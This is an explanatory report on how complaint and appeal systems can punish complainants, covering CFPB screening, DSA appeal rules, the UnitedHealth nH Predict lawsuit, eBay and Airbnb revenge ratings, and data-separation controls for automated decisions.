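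Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One national credit bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, accounted for more than 90% of them. Consumers often send the same complaint to all three bureaus, so unless fraudsters strongly prefer this bureau, either it rejects too many complaints or the other two miss a lot of fraud.

The bureaus have also screened complaints too aggressively before. In 2021 all three began giving most complaints an administrative response. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the CFPB criticized them in January 2022 for relying on "speculative criteria" to decide that third parties had sent complaints. Later that year the bureaus went back to answering most complaints on their substance, which suggests they could have done so all along.

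Outsiders can't easily check the screens. Complaints returned for suspected fraud don't appear in the CFPB's public database. In August the agency said it would also stop publishing consumers' own accounts because they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). ProPublica had used these accounts in several investigations (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*). The CFPB may soon have fewer people to do the checking itself, since its latest staffing plan would cut its complaint-handling team by 40% from its size at the start of 2025 (WTOP, 2026, *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB*).

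### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's 2022 *Digital Services Act* (DSA) has more detailed rules on people who complain often. It covers online platforms such as marketplaces, app stores and social networks. Under Article 20, people have at least six months to appeal, free of charge, when a platform removes their content, suspends their account or rejects their report about someone else's content.

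Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these appeals, which platforms may not make "solely on the basis of automated means" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). An article on Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog about constitutional law, argues that this wording seems to leave room for staff to supervise the system at a higher level. If so, a person may not have to read every appeal, and the DSA is weaker than the Platform Work Directive, which requires a human being to make any decision to suspend a courier.

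The volume of appeals explains why platforms would prefer the looser reading. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 489,532 appeals from EU users, not counting those about ads, and handled the typical one in less than a day, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Human reviewers could match that speed only if there were many of them or each review were very short.

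Many appeals succeed. EU users contested 165 million moderation decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures cited in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they reversed the original decision in 39.1% of the appeals they decided. The rate ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the fashion marketplace SHEIN. At SHEIN's rate, a seller who appealed 20 removals would expect to win about 19 times, so a long list of appeals is better evidence of the platform's mistakes than of the seller's conduct.

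### Suspending people who file hopeless appeals

Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to suspend the processing of reports and appeals from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. The platform has to warn them first, and the suspension may last only for a reasonable period. According to the DSA's preamble, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis, so an appeal that merely turns out to be wrong doesn't qualify.

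The platform has to assess each case individually. *Article 23* lists four circumstances that it must consider:

1. How many manifestly unfounded complaints the person sent in a given period
2. What share of the total they made up
3. How serious the misuse and its consequences were
4. What the person intended, if the platform can tell

The second factor protects people who have a lot to complain about. Ten hopeless appeals are 5% of the total for a seller who filed 200, but 100% for someone who filed only those 10. A filter based only on the number of hopeless appeals would treat the two alike and break the rule.

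Google's report describes how it applies this. Google typically sends a written warning to anyone who keeps submitting baseless legal notices, such as false copyright claims. If they continue, Google closes their notices unread for up to six months and sends an automatic reply, though they can appeal by post. Google suspended only 67 people this way in the first half of 2025.

Google suspended far more people for unfounded appeals than for unfounded notices. On Google Shopping alone, 40,355 users lost the ability to appeal during the same six months. Yet Google reversed its original decision in 73% of the Shopping appeals it decided on the merits. A minority of sellers who repeatedly send hopeless appeals could explain both figures. But with so many decisions reversed, a wrongful suspension is especially harmful, because the seller would probably have won some of the appeals that nobody reads.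 Google describes the warning, the six-month limit and the postal appeal for suspensions over notices, but not for suspensions over appeals.

Maynard counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded appeals across the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, including 1,516,915 at YouTube, and concludes that platforms suspend huge numbers of people. But the YouTube figure probably counts suspended appeals, not people. In its previous report, Google said that YouTube doesn't restrict users' ability to appeal, but it listed 114,362 suspended appeals about ads on YouTube. If the later figure was counted the same way, an advertiser who sent 50 appeals would appear 50 times. Without YouTube, the total is about 137,000.

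A user who loses an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. Maynard finds that these bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the 7,770 cases they decided in that half-year. This figure exaggerates how often the platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reports that many decisions go to the user by default because the platform didn't send the content in question (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Platforms also don't have to follow the decisions. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies fully reversed 65 of Google's decisions, and Google reported implementing 0% of adverse verdicts for every service.

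The largest platforms must hire independent auditors every year. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* found that these auditors gave more negative opinions on compliance with the content moderation rules, especially Articles 20, 22 and 23, than with any others.

### Why an accurate filter still blocks genuine complainants

Suppose a complaint portal has 100,000 users: 94,000 ordinary complainants, 4,000 abusive users, and 2,000 victims of identity theft, who complain many times because they have many false accounts to dispute. The portal's software flags users by the number and similarity of their complaints.

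| Group | Users | Share flagged | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive users | 4,000 | 90% | 3,600 |
| Identity theft victims | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Other genuine users | 94,000 | 1% | 940 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 5,540 |

The filter flags only 1,940 of 96,000 genuine users, so the vendor could truthfully say that it doesn't flag 98% of them. But those 1,940 people make up 35% of everyone it flags. The 98% is also an average across all genuine users. Among identity theft victims, who arguably need the portal most, half lose access to it.

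The result depends heavily on how common abuse is. If only 1,000 users were abusive and the other 3,000 were ordinary complainants, the same filter would flag 900 abusive users and 1,970 genuine ones, so 69% of the flags would be wrong. So it matters whether the CFPB or the consumer groups are closer to right about the five million complaints. An agency that doesn't know the rate of abuse can't know what share of the people it blocks are genuine, however well the filter did in the vendor's tests.

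Human review can greatly reduce wrongful blocks. Suppose a reviewer reads the complaints of all 5,540 flagged users, clears 80% of the genuine users and mistakenly clears 10% of the abusive ones. The portal would then block 3,240 abusive users and 388 genuine ones, so about 11% of the blocks would be wrong. The reviewer would have to read the complaints of fewer than 6% of all users. A warning could reduce the errors further if it told people what was wrong and let them explain. An identity theft victim, for example, could send a police report.

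The remaining 388 people still need a way to regain access. A six-month limit eventually restores it even if every appeal fails, whereas a permanent block would not.

### Where abuse control becomes retaliation

A rule against abusive complaints and a punishment for complaining can use the same data, but they differ in what the system counts and what happens afterwards to the person who complained.

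| Safeguard | FCRA frivolous-dispute rule | DSA Article 23 | CFPB's proposed abuse category |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts against the person | Flaws in this dispute, or a repeat with nothing new | Frequent, manifestly unfounded complaints | "Appears to be abusing" the process |
| Warning | No, but a notice with reasons afterwards | Yes, beforehand | Not specified |
| Proportion | Affects one dispute | Number, share, seriousness and intent | Not specified |
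| Time limit | Not needed | "Reasonable period" | Not specified |
| Way to challenge it | Send the missing information, or sue | Yes, according to the preamble | Not specified |
| Effect on other services | None provided for | Stops only the handling of reports and appeals | Not specified |

The most important safeguard is to count only complaints that lack merit, so that the system penalizes people for wasting time and not for complaining. This works only if the decisions about merit are reliable. If software rejected the borrower's first three disputes and no person read them, a record of "three unfounded disputes" shows only that she has disputed three times. A careful system would count only the rejections that a person had checked, and remove any that someone later overturned.

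A proportionate, time-limited response stays in line with the harm the abuse causes. Hopeless complaints waste staff time, so a platform can fairly stop handling a person's complaints for a while. That harm doesn't justify closing a seller's shop or raising a borrower's interest rate. Article 23 lets a platform suspend its whole service to people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but for people who frequently make hopeless complaints it provides only for a suspension of complaint handling.

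Even a suspension that only blocks complaints can affect services where the person did nothing wrong. Google's suspensions for baseless legal notices apply to every Google service that the same internal operation covers. If someone sent false copyright claims about videos, Google might then refuse to read their report of a defamatory review on Maps, although the earlier claims have no bearing on whether that report is justified. Google could reasonably answer that a serial abuser would otherwise switch to another service's form. A compromise would be to read the first notice the person sends to each of the other services and extend the suspension only if that notice is also baseless.

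A suspended person must be able to appeal outside the channel that the system has closed. If software closes all of a person's messages unread, it will also close the one in which they explain that the suspension was a mistake. Google's postal appeal solves this problem, but it is slow and may be of little use to a seller who is losing sales every day.

The CFPB could add most of these safeguards to its proposed category without new legislation. It could define abuse by the merit of past complaints, require a warning, and have its own staff, rather than the company named in the complaint, confirm each decision. Until it does, the borrower is safer disputing the phone bill directly with each bureau as well as through the portal. She can sue a bureau under the FCRA if it fails to reasonably investigate a direct dispute, but the law that created the portal gives her no right to sue over an unanswered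 complaint.

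## Health insurance appeals and repeat denials

A patient who wins an appeal against a health insurer may get only a few more days of care, because the insurer can review the case again and issue a new denial. Patients suing UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, say that it let software decide when their care should end and issued new denials to punish people who won appeals.

The lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, concerns Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. About half of those eligible get it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Most of the disputes are about nursing home care after a hospital stay. The insurer regularly reviews whether the patient still needs to be there. If it decides she doesn't, it sends her a notice with the date it will stop paying. She can appeal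 to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that can restore her coverage.

### What nH Predict estimates

The software, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and renamed Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients say the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care and when she should leave. It also estimates how much function she will regain, how much therapy she needs and how likely she is to return to the hospital, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

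Suppose similar patients stayed for 17 days on average. A family can use that figure to decide when to install a handrail at home, but it is a poor reason for an insurer to stop paying on day 17, because a particular patient may have caught an infection on day 12.

The patients allege that UnitedHealth treated the estimate as a limit. They say managers told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. One percent of 17 days is about four hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer, but only by ending another patient's stay early.

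UnitedHealth denies this. It says that nurses and therapists called care coordinators can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 physicians decides, using Medicare's criteria and without relying on nH Predict.

However, UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use the tool to help set review dates, but that they set the final schedule using their own clinical judgment. An insurer can end coverage only at a review, so the schedule matters even if every physician ignores the estimate. If each review carried a 5% risk of a wrong denial, a patient with three reviews in three weeks would face a total risk of about 14%, and one with seven would face about 30%.

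A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). But naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed.

### Few patients appeal, and most who do win

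In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests to approve care in advance. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, but he draws on data from the health research group KFF. The figures imply about 384,000 appeals and more than 300,000 reversals, or roughly one reversal for every ten refusals. They cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and exclude decisions to end a nursing home stay that has already begun.

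The lawsuit has made two more dramatic claims famous, that only 0.2% of patients appeal and that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Neither number is reliable. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly cover people under 65. The 90% is the patients' estimate of how many appeals succeed. They cite no data for it, and UnitedHealth denies it. Carol Clemens, one of the eight patients in the case, lost all three appeals that the complaint describes.

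Even a correct reversal rate doesn't show how often insurers' refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win only because their doctor sends a missing document. The share of wrong refusals in 2023 was about 10% if every refusal that nobody appealed was right, and more than 80% if those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. To narrow this range, an auditor would have to re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

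### A new denial two days after a successful appeal

The best-documented repeat denial appears in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Frank Perry was in a nursing home after a fall that gave him a severe concussion. On May 10, 2023, UnitedHealth notified him that it would stop paying. He got that decision overturned on May 13, but UnitedHealth sent him a new notice on May 15, and he lost both of his appeals against it. The complaint mentions the lost appeals but not the earlier reversal. It says he went home on May 20 because he couldn't afford to stay, and fell again the next day.

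Glennette Kell had metal pins in her leg and couldn't walk. According to the complaint, she received a second denial letter on September 26, 2023, and the independent reviewer restored her coverage the next day. UnitedHealth notified her of another denial on October 5. She appealed again, lost twice, and paid about $10,000 herself.

Jackie Martin received three denials within a month and appealed the first two. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he didn't appeal the third because he thought it "inevitable" that another would follow even if he won. He died four days after going home. Kell also expected more denials, so she went home after another operation that November even though her doctor had referred her to a nursing home. Repeat denials can discourage sick patients from appealing, whatever the insurer's reason for them.

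The patients allege that UnitedHealth instructs its staff to send a new denial immediately after each successful appeal. They also say it will "punish successful appeals" by immediately asking for updated medical records, so that it can start the process again. UnitedHealth denies both allegations.

UnitedHealth's own dates for Perry are good evidence that a new denial can follow a successful appeal within days. The lawsuit offers much weaker evidence that this is common, because lawyers choose plaintiffs with striking stories. Its evidence of deliberate punishment is weaker still, because the complaint cites no document or witness for the alleged instruction, and Kell's second letter arrived before the reviewer announced that she had won. Independent reviewers also upheld the later denials in both cases, so those denials may have had a proper medical basis.

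In April 2026 a federal appeals court held that UnitedHealth had "effectively stonewalled" a woman over a $59,000 surgery bill by sending her a series of nearly identical denial letters, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UnitedHealthcare Owes Fees, Penalties for Wrongly Denied Claim* (2026). The dispute was about one unpaid bill, not new denials after a successful appeal.

### Three explanations for repeat denials

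A successful appeal establishes that the patient needed care on a particular date. She may recover a week later, and Medicare requires nursing homes to reassess patients regularly, so an insurer does nothing wrong if it reviews her again and finds that she can go home.

Suppose the software predicted that a patient would leave on day 17, but an independent reviewer rules on day 20 that she still needs to stay. If nobody enters the ruling, the software lists her as three days overdue and immediately suggests another review. Nobody intends to punish her, but the software treats her as if she had never won the appeal. The insurer could fix this by resetting the predicted date after each successful appeal.

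The next review is a punishment if someone schedules it earlier or makes it stricter because the patient won her appeal. An insurer could have a financial motive for this as well as resentment, since patients who learn that winning gains them little will appeal less.

An investigator could start by comparing two groups of patients who stayed longer than the software predicted. One group stayed because they won an appeal, and the other because the insurer's physician approved more time. The table uses invented numbers to show how many days might pass before the next denial in each group.

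| Explanation | After a successful appeal | After the insurer's own approval | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine review | 7 days | 7 days | Notes showing that the patient has improved |
| Prediction ignores the appeal | 2 days | 2 days | The old discharge date, still in the file after the ruling |
| Punishment | 2 days | 7 days | Instructions or bonuses linked to appeals |

The pattern in the last row would suggest that the appeal made a difference, but not that anyone meant to punish the patient. It could also have an innocent cause, because the insurer had already judged the appeal winners ready to leave and they may have been healthier than the other group. The investigator would have to compare patients in similar condition, and should also check how often second denials are upheld on appeal. If independent reviewers overturned second denials as often as first ones, the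 new reviews probably weren't detecting real recoveries.

The patients' lawyers may soon have some of this evidence. UnitedHealth has agreed to provide data on how many notices it issued. In March 2026 the court ordered it to hand over its policies and training materials for nursing home claims since 2017, documents on how nH Predict works, and the evaluations and disciplinary records of the staff who make recommendations about care. It doesn't have to provide the tool's source code, rules or data, so the lawyers can't run a replay test. They may not need one, because they could fill in the table from the dates of each patient's reviews, notices and appeals, though not from the total number of notices.

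### Where the lawsuit stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose coverage. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the contractual duty of good faith to proceed. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

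Medicare patients normally have to go through every level of appeal before they can sue, which can take years. None of these patients had done so, but Tunheim excused them because they had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would be futile, as Snowbeck reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The patients had cited the repeat denials as one reason that further appeals would be futile. Humana, which also used naviHealth and faces a similar lawsuit, argues in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that patients who won appeals have shown that appeals work. Appeals do work for the days that a win covers, but a win may not cover many days if a new denial comes two days later.

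In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the patients until December 31 to ask for a class action and set a trial date of about December 6, 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may have changed, because on September 1 she extended one of the patients' deadlines by a month and asked both sides to propose changes to the others (Elkins, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). She also let UnitedHealth add a defense, which UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies as the filed rate doctrine, a rule that generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved.

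Even if the patients win, they probably won't get a ruling on whether the repeat denials were retaliation. The good-faith claim comes closest to raising that question, but Tunheim has limited both claims to breaches of the plan documents.

### Rules about effects and rules about motives

Other parts of US health law more directly protect people who complain. Medicaid is the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and private companies run many of its plans. Under 42 CFR 438.100(c), states must ensure that a member's use of their rights "does not adversely affect the way" a plan treats them. The rule doesn't refer to motive or knowledge. Under 42 CFR 483.10, nursing home residents may voice grievances "without discrimination or reprisal" and without fear of either. "Reprisal" normally means an act intended to punish someone for the grievance.

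Medicare Advantage doesn't seem to have an equally broad rule for patients. Under 42 CFR 422.110, a plan may not limit coverage because of someone's health, medical history or past claims, but the rule doesn't mention appeals. The standard member booklet does promise fair treatment to members who appeal. That promise could matter in *Lokken*, where the surviving claims depend on such documents. However, the terms the patients have cited concern who makes decisions and what a denial letter must explain. The nursing home rule binds the home where Kell stayed, not her insurer.

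The Medicaid wording suits software better. Suppose an insurer's program starts a new review whenever an appeal decision arrives. A patient's next review was due on day 27, but she wins an appeal on day 20, so the program moves the review to day 22, when a physician ends her coverage. She loses five days of coverage, worth $1,860 at the $372 a day that Clemens's nursing home charged. Nobody meant to punish her, so a rule against reprisals probably wouldn't help. The Medicaid rule arguably would, because her appeal brought the review forward. Designers can also test for this problem by checking that winning an appeal does not make the next review come sooner. Article 22 of the Platform Work Directive has the same advantage for couriers.

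The main objection is that an appeal can properly lead to a worse result. If the patient sends in new records showing that she now walks unaided, the insurer has a good reason to stop paying. The Medicaid wording, read literally, would forbid this, and people who no longer needed care could appeal just to delay the next review. Courts would probably have to allow honest medical reassessments, and would then be examining the insurer's reasons again. Heavy fines also seem unfair when nobody intended or could have foreseen the effect. A sensible compromise would make the insurer correct the system and pay for the lost days whenever an appeal made things worse, but fine it only for deliberate or reckless conduct.

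Rules worded in terms of effects also have gaps. If the software ignores a successful appeal, the appeal hasn't made the patient's treatment worse, so the Medicaid rule may not apply. She needs a rule that makes the insurer follow the appeal decision until her condition changes. A threat that frightens someone out of appealing may also leave no later effect to measure, whereas the nursing home rule covers fear of reprisal. The Medicaid rule places its duty on the state, so a member may find it hard to sue her plan for a violation. A plan could also argue that the rule doesn't cover appeals, because its list of rights doesn't mention them and they come from another part of the regulations.

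### Doctors and others who support an appeal

Sick patients often depend on other people to appeal for them. When UnitedHealth refused to pay for Darlene Buckner's care after heart surgery, a hospital case worker appealed on November 16, 2023, and won within two days. Perry's wife, a physician, called the company about one of his later denials, and it then approved a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. An insurer could therefore reduce appeals by pressuring doctors, for instance by dropping from its network those who contest the most denials.

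Medicaid plans must ensure that nobody takes "punitive action" against a provider who supports a patient's appeal (42 CFR 438.410). The Medicare Advantage rules are narrower, and prohibit plans from punishing a physician for supporting a patient's request for a fast decision or a fast internal appeal (42 CFR 422.570 and 422.584). Appeals to an independent reviewer about the end of a nursing home stay follow a different procedure, so a doctor who supports one would probably have to rely on 42 CFR 422.206, which stops plans from restricting what health professionals say on behalf of patients about their care.

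The word "punitive" causes the same difficulty as "reprisal". If a program drops doctors with high administrative costs, and each contested denial adds to those costs, the insurer can say it was saving money, not punishing anyone.

### Federal limits on automated denials

Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), a physician or another suitably qualified health professional must review a case before a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. Since 2024, plans have also had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's own circumstances. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees these plans, issued guidance on how this applies to software. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but it must reassess her condition before ending her care and may not rely on the prediction alone.

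In its *Letter from Defendants* (2025), UnitedHealth argued that these Medicare rules already cover who may deny care and how plans may use AI, so a court shouldn't decide the same questions under contract law. Judge Tunheim refused to reconsider his ruling.

The federal rules do more to prevent a careless first denial than a repeat denial. In the day 22 example, the insurer complies with the rules because a physician reassesses the patient, even though her successful appeal triggered the review. CMS could close this gap by requiring insurers to state in any new denial what has changed in the patient's condition since the independent reviewer's decision.

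In April 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decided not to adopt a proposed rule on fair access to care when plans use AI. Another rule requires plans, starting in 2026, to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorization and to publish yearly figures on denials and successful appeals. Those figures won't show how many patients won an appeal and then received another denial.

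## Keeping complaints away from later decisions: eBay, Airbnb and data separation

An insurer can't punish a patient for an appeal it doesn't know about, but it has to know about the appeal to pay for her care. Online marketplaces have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. Their users punished each other for bad reviews, so eBay and Airbnb changed who could see a review and when. Both companies let researchers use their data, and Airbnb tested its change in a randomized experiment.

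### Revenge ratings on eBay

After each eBay sale, the buyer and the seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative. eBay published every rating immediately, so whoever rated second could answer a bad rating with another. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels looked for signs of such retaliation in about 700,000 sales from seven countries in 2006 and 2007.

A buyer and seller can give each other bad ratings without retaliating, because a sale that goes wrong can annoy both sides. If that were the only reason, it shouldn't matter who rates first, but the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and only 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who gave a negative rating also did so faster after receiving one, with a median delay of 0.77 days, compared with about three days after a positive rating.

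Retaliation was rare, at less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated, but the threat of it probably silenced many more buyers. An earlier study that Bolton and colleagues cite estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of sales, but less than 2% of buyers' ratings on eBay's US and German sites were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. The 21% depends on assumptions about why people stay silent, and some mildly dissatisfied buyers may not have bothered to rate. Still, an employer should be wary of treating a low number of reprisals as a good sign, since it may mean that few employees dare to complain.

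### Two remedies in the laboratory

eBay considered two remedies. It could hide both ratings until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed. Or it could keep the open ratings and let buyers add a second score, which sellers would see only as an average over many buyers.

Bolton and colleagues tested both in 2007 with 192 students in Cologne. Each student used one rating system. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose its quality, from 0 to 100%. The winning buyer paid automatically, so a seller had no honest reason to rate a buyer badly.

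| | Open ratings | Hidden ratings | Open ratings plus averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a rating score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gain in market efficiency over open ratings | | 16% (not statistically significant) | 27% |

Both remedies made a good reputation more informative, mainly because buyers became stricter about mediocre goods. But hiding the ratings also made people rate less often, probably because a seller could no longer give a positive rating in the hope of getting one back.

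eBay chose the averaged score and introduced it in spring 2007. Buyers could give one to five stars for things such as shipping speed, and sellers saw an average only once they had at least ten scores. When a buyer left a negative open rating, the seller retaliated 46.8% of the time. When a buyer left a positive open rating but gave the seller the lowest detailed scores, the figure was 0.4%. Some buyers seem to have used this deliberately, since about 15% of those who gave the lowest scores left a positive open rating.

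The researchers had advised eBay on the redesign, so they had a stake in the results. They report that sellers with good detailed scores became more likely to sell their goods, but eBay asked the researchers to keep those data confidential, so nobody else can check this.

The open ratings hardly changed, and in May 2008 eBay went further by barring sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. eBay's *Upcoming Changes to Feedback* (2008) explains that fear of retaliation had made some buyers reluctant to hold sellers accountable. Sellers lost a way to warn each other about buyers who didn't pay or who threatened them with bad ratings. eBay could probably accept this loss because buyers normally pay before the seller ships, which gives them fewer chances to cheat.

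### Airbnb reveals both reviews at once

Airbnb continued to let guests and hosts review each other but changed the timing. Until July 2014, it published each review immediately, and guests and hosts had 30 days to write one, according to *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021). Under the new system, they have 14 days, and neither can read the other's review until both have written one or the 14 days are up.

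Before adopting this system, Airbnb began testing it on May 8, 2014, by randomly assigning hosts to hidden reviews or immediate publication. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) analyzed roughly 115,000 stays that ended in May and June. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings when Airbnb hid the reviews. Yet guests wrote 12% more reviews with negative text, and hosts wrote 17% more. Milder criticism became more common and the harshest ratings rarer, as one would expect if some one-star ratings had been revenge.

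The effects were small in absolute terms. The share of guests' reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%, and the share with five stars fell from 74% to 73%. Part of the increase in criticism came from people writing more reviews of every kind. Fradkin and colleagues also found that the more honest reviews didn't reduce adverse selection, meaning they didn't noticeably help guests avoid the worse listings.

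Hosts wrote about 10% more reviews under the new system and guests about 2% more, whereas the students in Cologne rated less often when the ratings were hidden. Airbnb's users were apparently curious about what the other side had written, and had to write a review to find out early. Because the side effect differed between the two settings, an organization that copies this control should measure whether people complain more or less afterwards.

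### Why an employer is harder to restrain than a host

On both eBay and Airbnb, people retaliated less when they couldn't see the criticism before they acted. A supervisor's rating of an employee who has reported him is much like the second review in such an exchange. If HR collects the rating before telling the supervisor about the report, he can't use the rating to retaliate.

But a sale or a stay is over in days, and each side can give only one rating. Once Airbnb has published both reviews, the host and guest never have to deal with each other again. An employer or insurer makes decisions about a complainant for years and can keep her complaint on file throughout, so hiding it for 14 days protects her only from decisions made in that period.

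eBay and Airbnb were also third parties to the disputes, with a commercial interest in reliable ratings. A company that handles complaints about itself runs the complaint system, makes the later decisions and may benefit if people keep quiet. It may therefore need outside pressure to adopt controls that eBay adopted for business reasons.

### Storage, access and permitted inputs

The most basic control is to store complaints in a separate database that the scoring or ranking program has no permission to read. Case handlers can open only the cases assigned to them, and managers can open none. Confidentiality law already requires much of this for some whistleblower reports. The separation also has to cover copies, such as nightly exports, search indexes and vendors' test files.

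A list of permitted fields keeps complaint data out of a model better than a list of forbidden ones. If the rule only forbids "complaints" and "grievances", someone who later adds "HR contacts this year" to the staff records may feed complaint data into the model without noticing. With a list of permitted fields, the new field stays out until someone approves it.

These two controls would have helped some of the complainants in the earlier examples but not others.

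| Complainant | What carried the complaint into the decision | What would probably have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary warehouse worker | Number of personnel cases | Ban on complaint data |
| Courier | Number of support cases | Ban on complaint data |
| Borrower with the online lender | Number of changes to her credit file | Removing the proxy |
| Order picker | Paid hours that included interviews | Correcting the hours |
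| Order picker | Supervisor's lower rating | Delayed disclosure, then a different rater |
| Medicare patient | Appeal decision that triggered a new review | Review dates that an appeal can't bring forward |

To find proxies, a designer can train a second model to predict who has complained using only the permitted fields. Suppose 40 of 1,000 employees have complained. A random selection of 40 employees would include one or two of them. If the 40 employees the model ranks as most likely to have complained include 25 who did, the fields reveal a lot about who has complained, and the designer can check which fields the model relied on.

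Removing a proxy can make a model less accurate, as it would if the online lender dropped the count of file changes. The lender could instead ignore only the changes that a dispute had caused, but then its software would need data about the dispute.

### Delay, review and logs

Delayed disclosure could have protected the picker from the lower rating. HR would ask the supervisor for all his ratings, lock them, and only then tell him about the report. But damaged racking can collapse, so someone has to act on the report at once, and the supervisor may guess who made it even if HR doesn't tell him. An accused person also needs a fair chance to answer. Bolton and colleagues saw a similar problem with hidden ratings on eBay, where a dishonest seller could keep cheating buyers until the first bad rating appeared.

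The delay also doesn't protect the picker's rating next quarter, because the supervisor will know about the complaint by then. The company would do better to have someone else rate the picker. eBay's 2008 change worked similarly, by taking the means of retaliation away from the person the complaint was about.

Another control is human review of any serious decision against someone who has recently complained. The EEOC suggests that employers have an HR specialist, lawyer or other designated person review all significant proposed decisions. The reviewer should ask for the reasons and supporting documents, and check that performance ratings have a sound factual basis. The agency adds that these steps don't protect an employer from liability if it retaliates anyway.

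A review that covers only recent complainants needs a definition of "recent." A 90-day limit, like the one in California's law on warehouse quotas, would have missed the temporary worker, who lost her contract after four months, and the laboratory technician, who lost hers after seven. A better rule is to continue the reviews as long as any trace of the complaint remains in the data the program uses. The picker's interviews drop out of his score after four weeks, but a count of personnel cases that never resets would require review for the rest of an employee's career, which is a good reason to delete the count.

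A reviewer needs records of which data the program used. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that these records should cover the whole process, from the commissioning of a system to the effects of its decisions, because many problems start outside the model. They call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible never think to record the organizational side. A log of the program's inputs for the picker would show 160 hours and a rating of 3, but not who chose to count all paid hours, whether anyone objected, or when the supervisor found out about the report.

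Cobbe and colleagues also warn that recording everything creates risks to privacy. In a complaint system, the log can reveal who complained. If a personnel file contains the entry "sent for review: recent complaint", every manager who opens the file learns of the complaint that the separate database was supposed to hide. The reason for the review therefore belongs in a log that managers can't read.

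### A blind system can't correct what it can't see

All these controls also withhold information that could protect the person who complained. The picker's scoring program already had no access to complaints, and it dismissed him anyway because it didn't adjust his measured speed of 90%. A program with data on the interviews could have corrected for them and kept him above the cut-off.

Using complaint data can help with a learned model too. Suppose the company replaces its formula with a model that predicts each picker's speed next month. In past data, most people measured at 90% stayed at 90%, but complainants measured at 90% went back to 100% once their interviews ended. A model without complaint data would predict about 90% for the picker, while a model with that data would correctly predict 100%.

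But suppose the company then trains the model to predict who will resign within a year. Complainants resigned more often in the past, perhaps because their supervisors made them miserable. A model trained on complaint data will therefore rate the picker as more likely to resign because he made a complaint. The prediction may be accurate, but it turns earlier retaliation into a reason to deny him a promotion. So it isn't safe to give a model the complaint field just because the field once made its predictions fairer.

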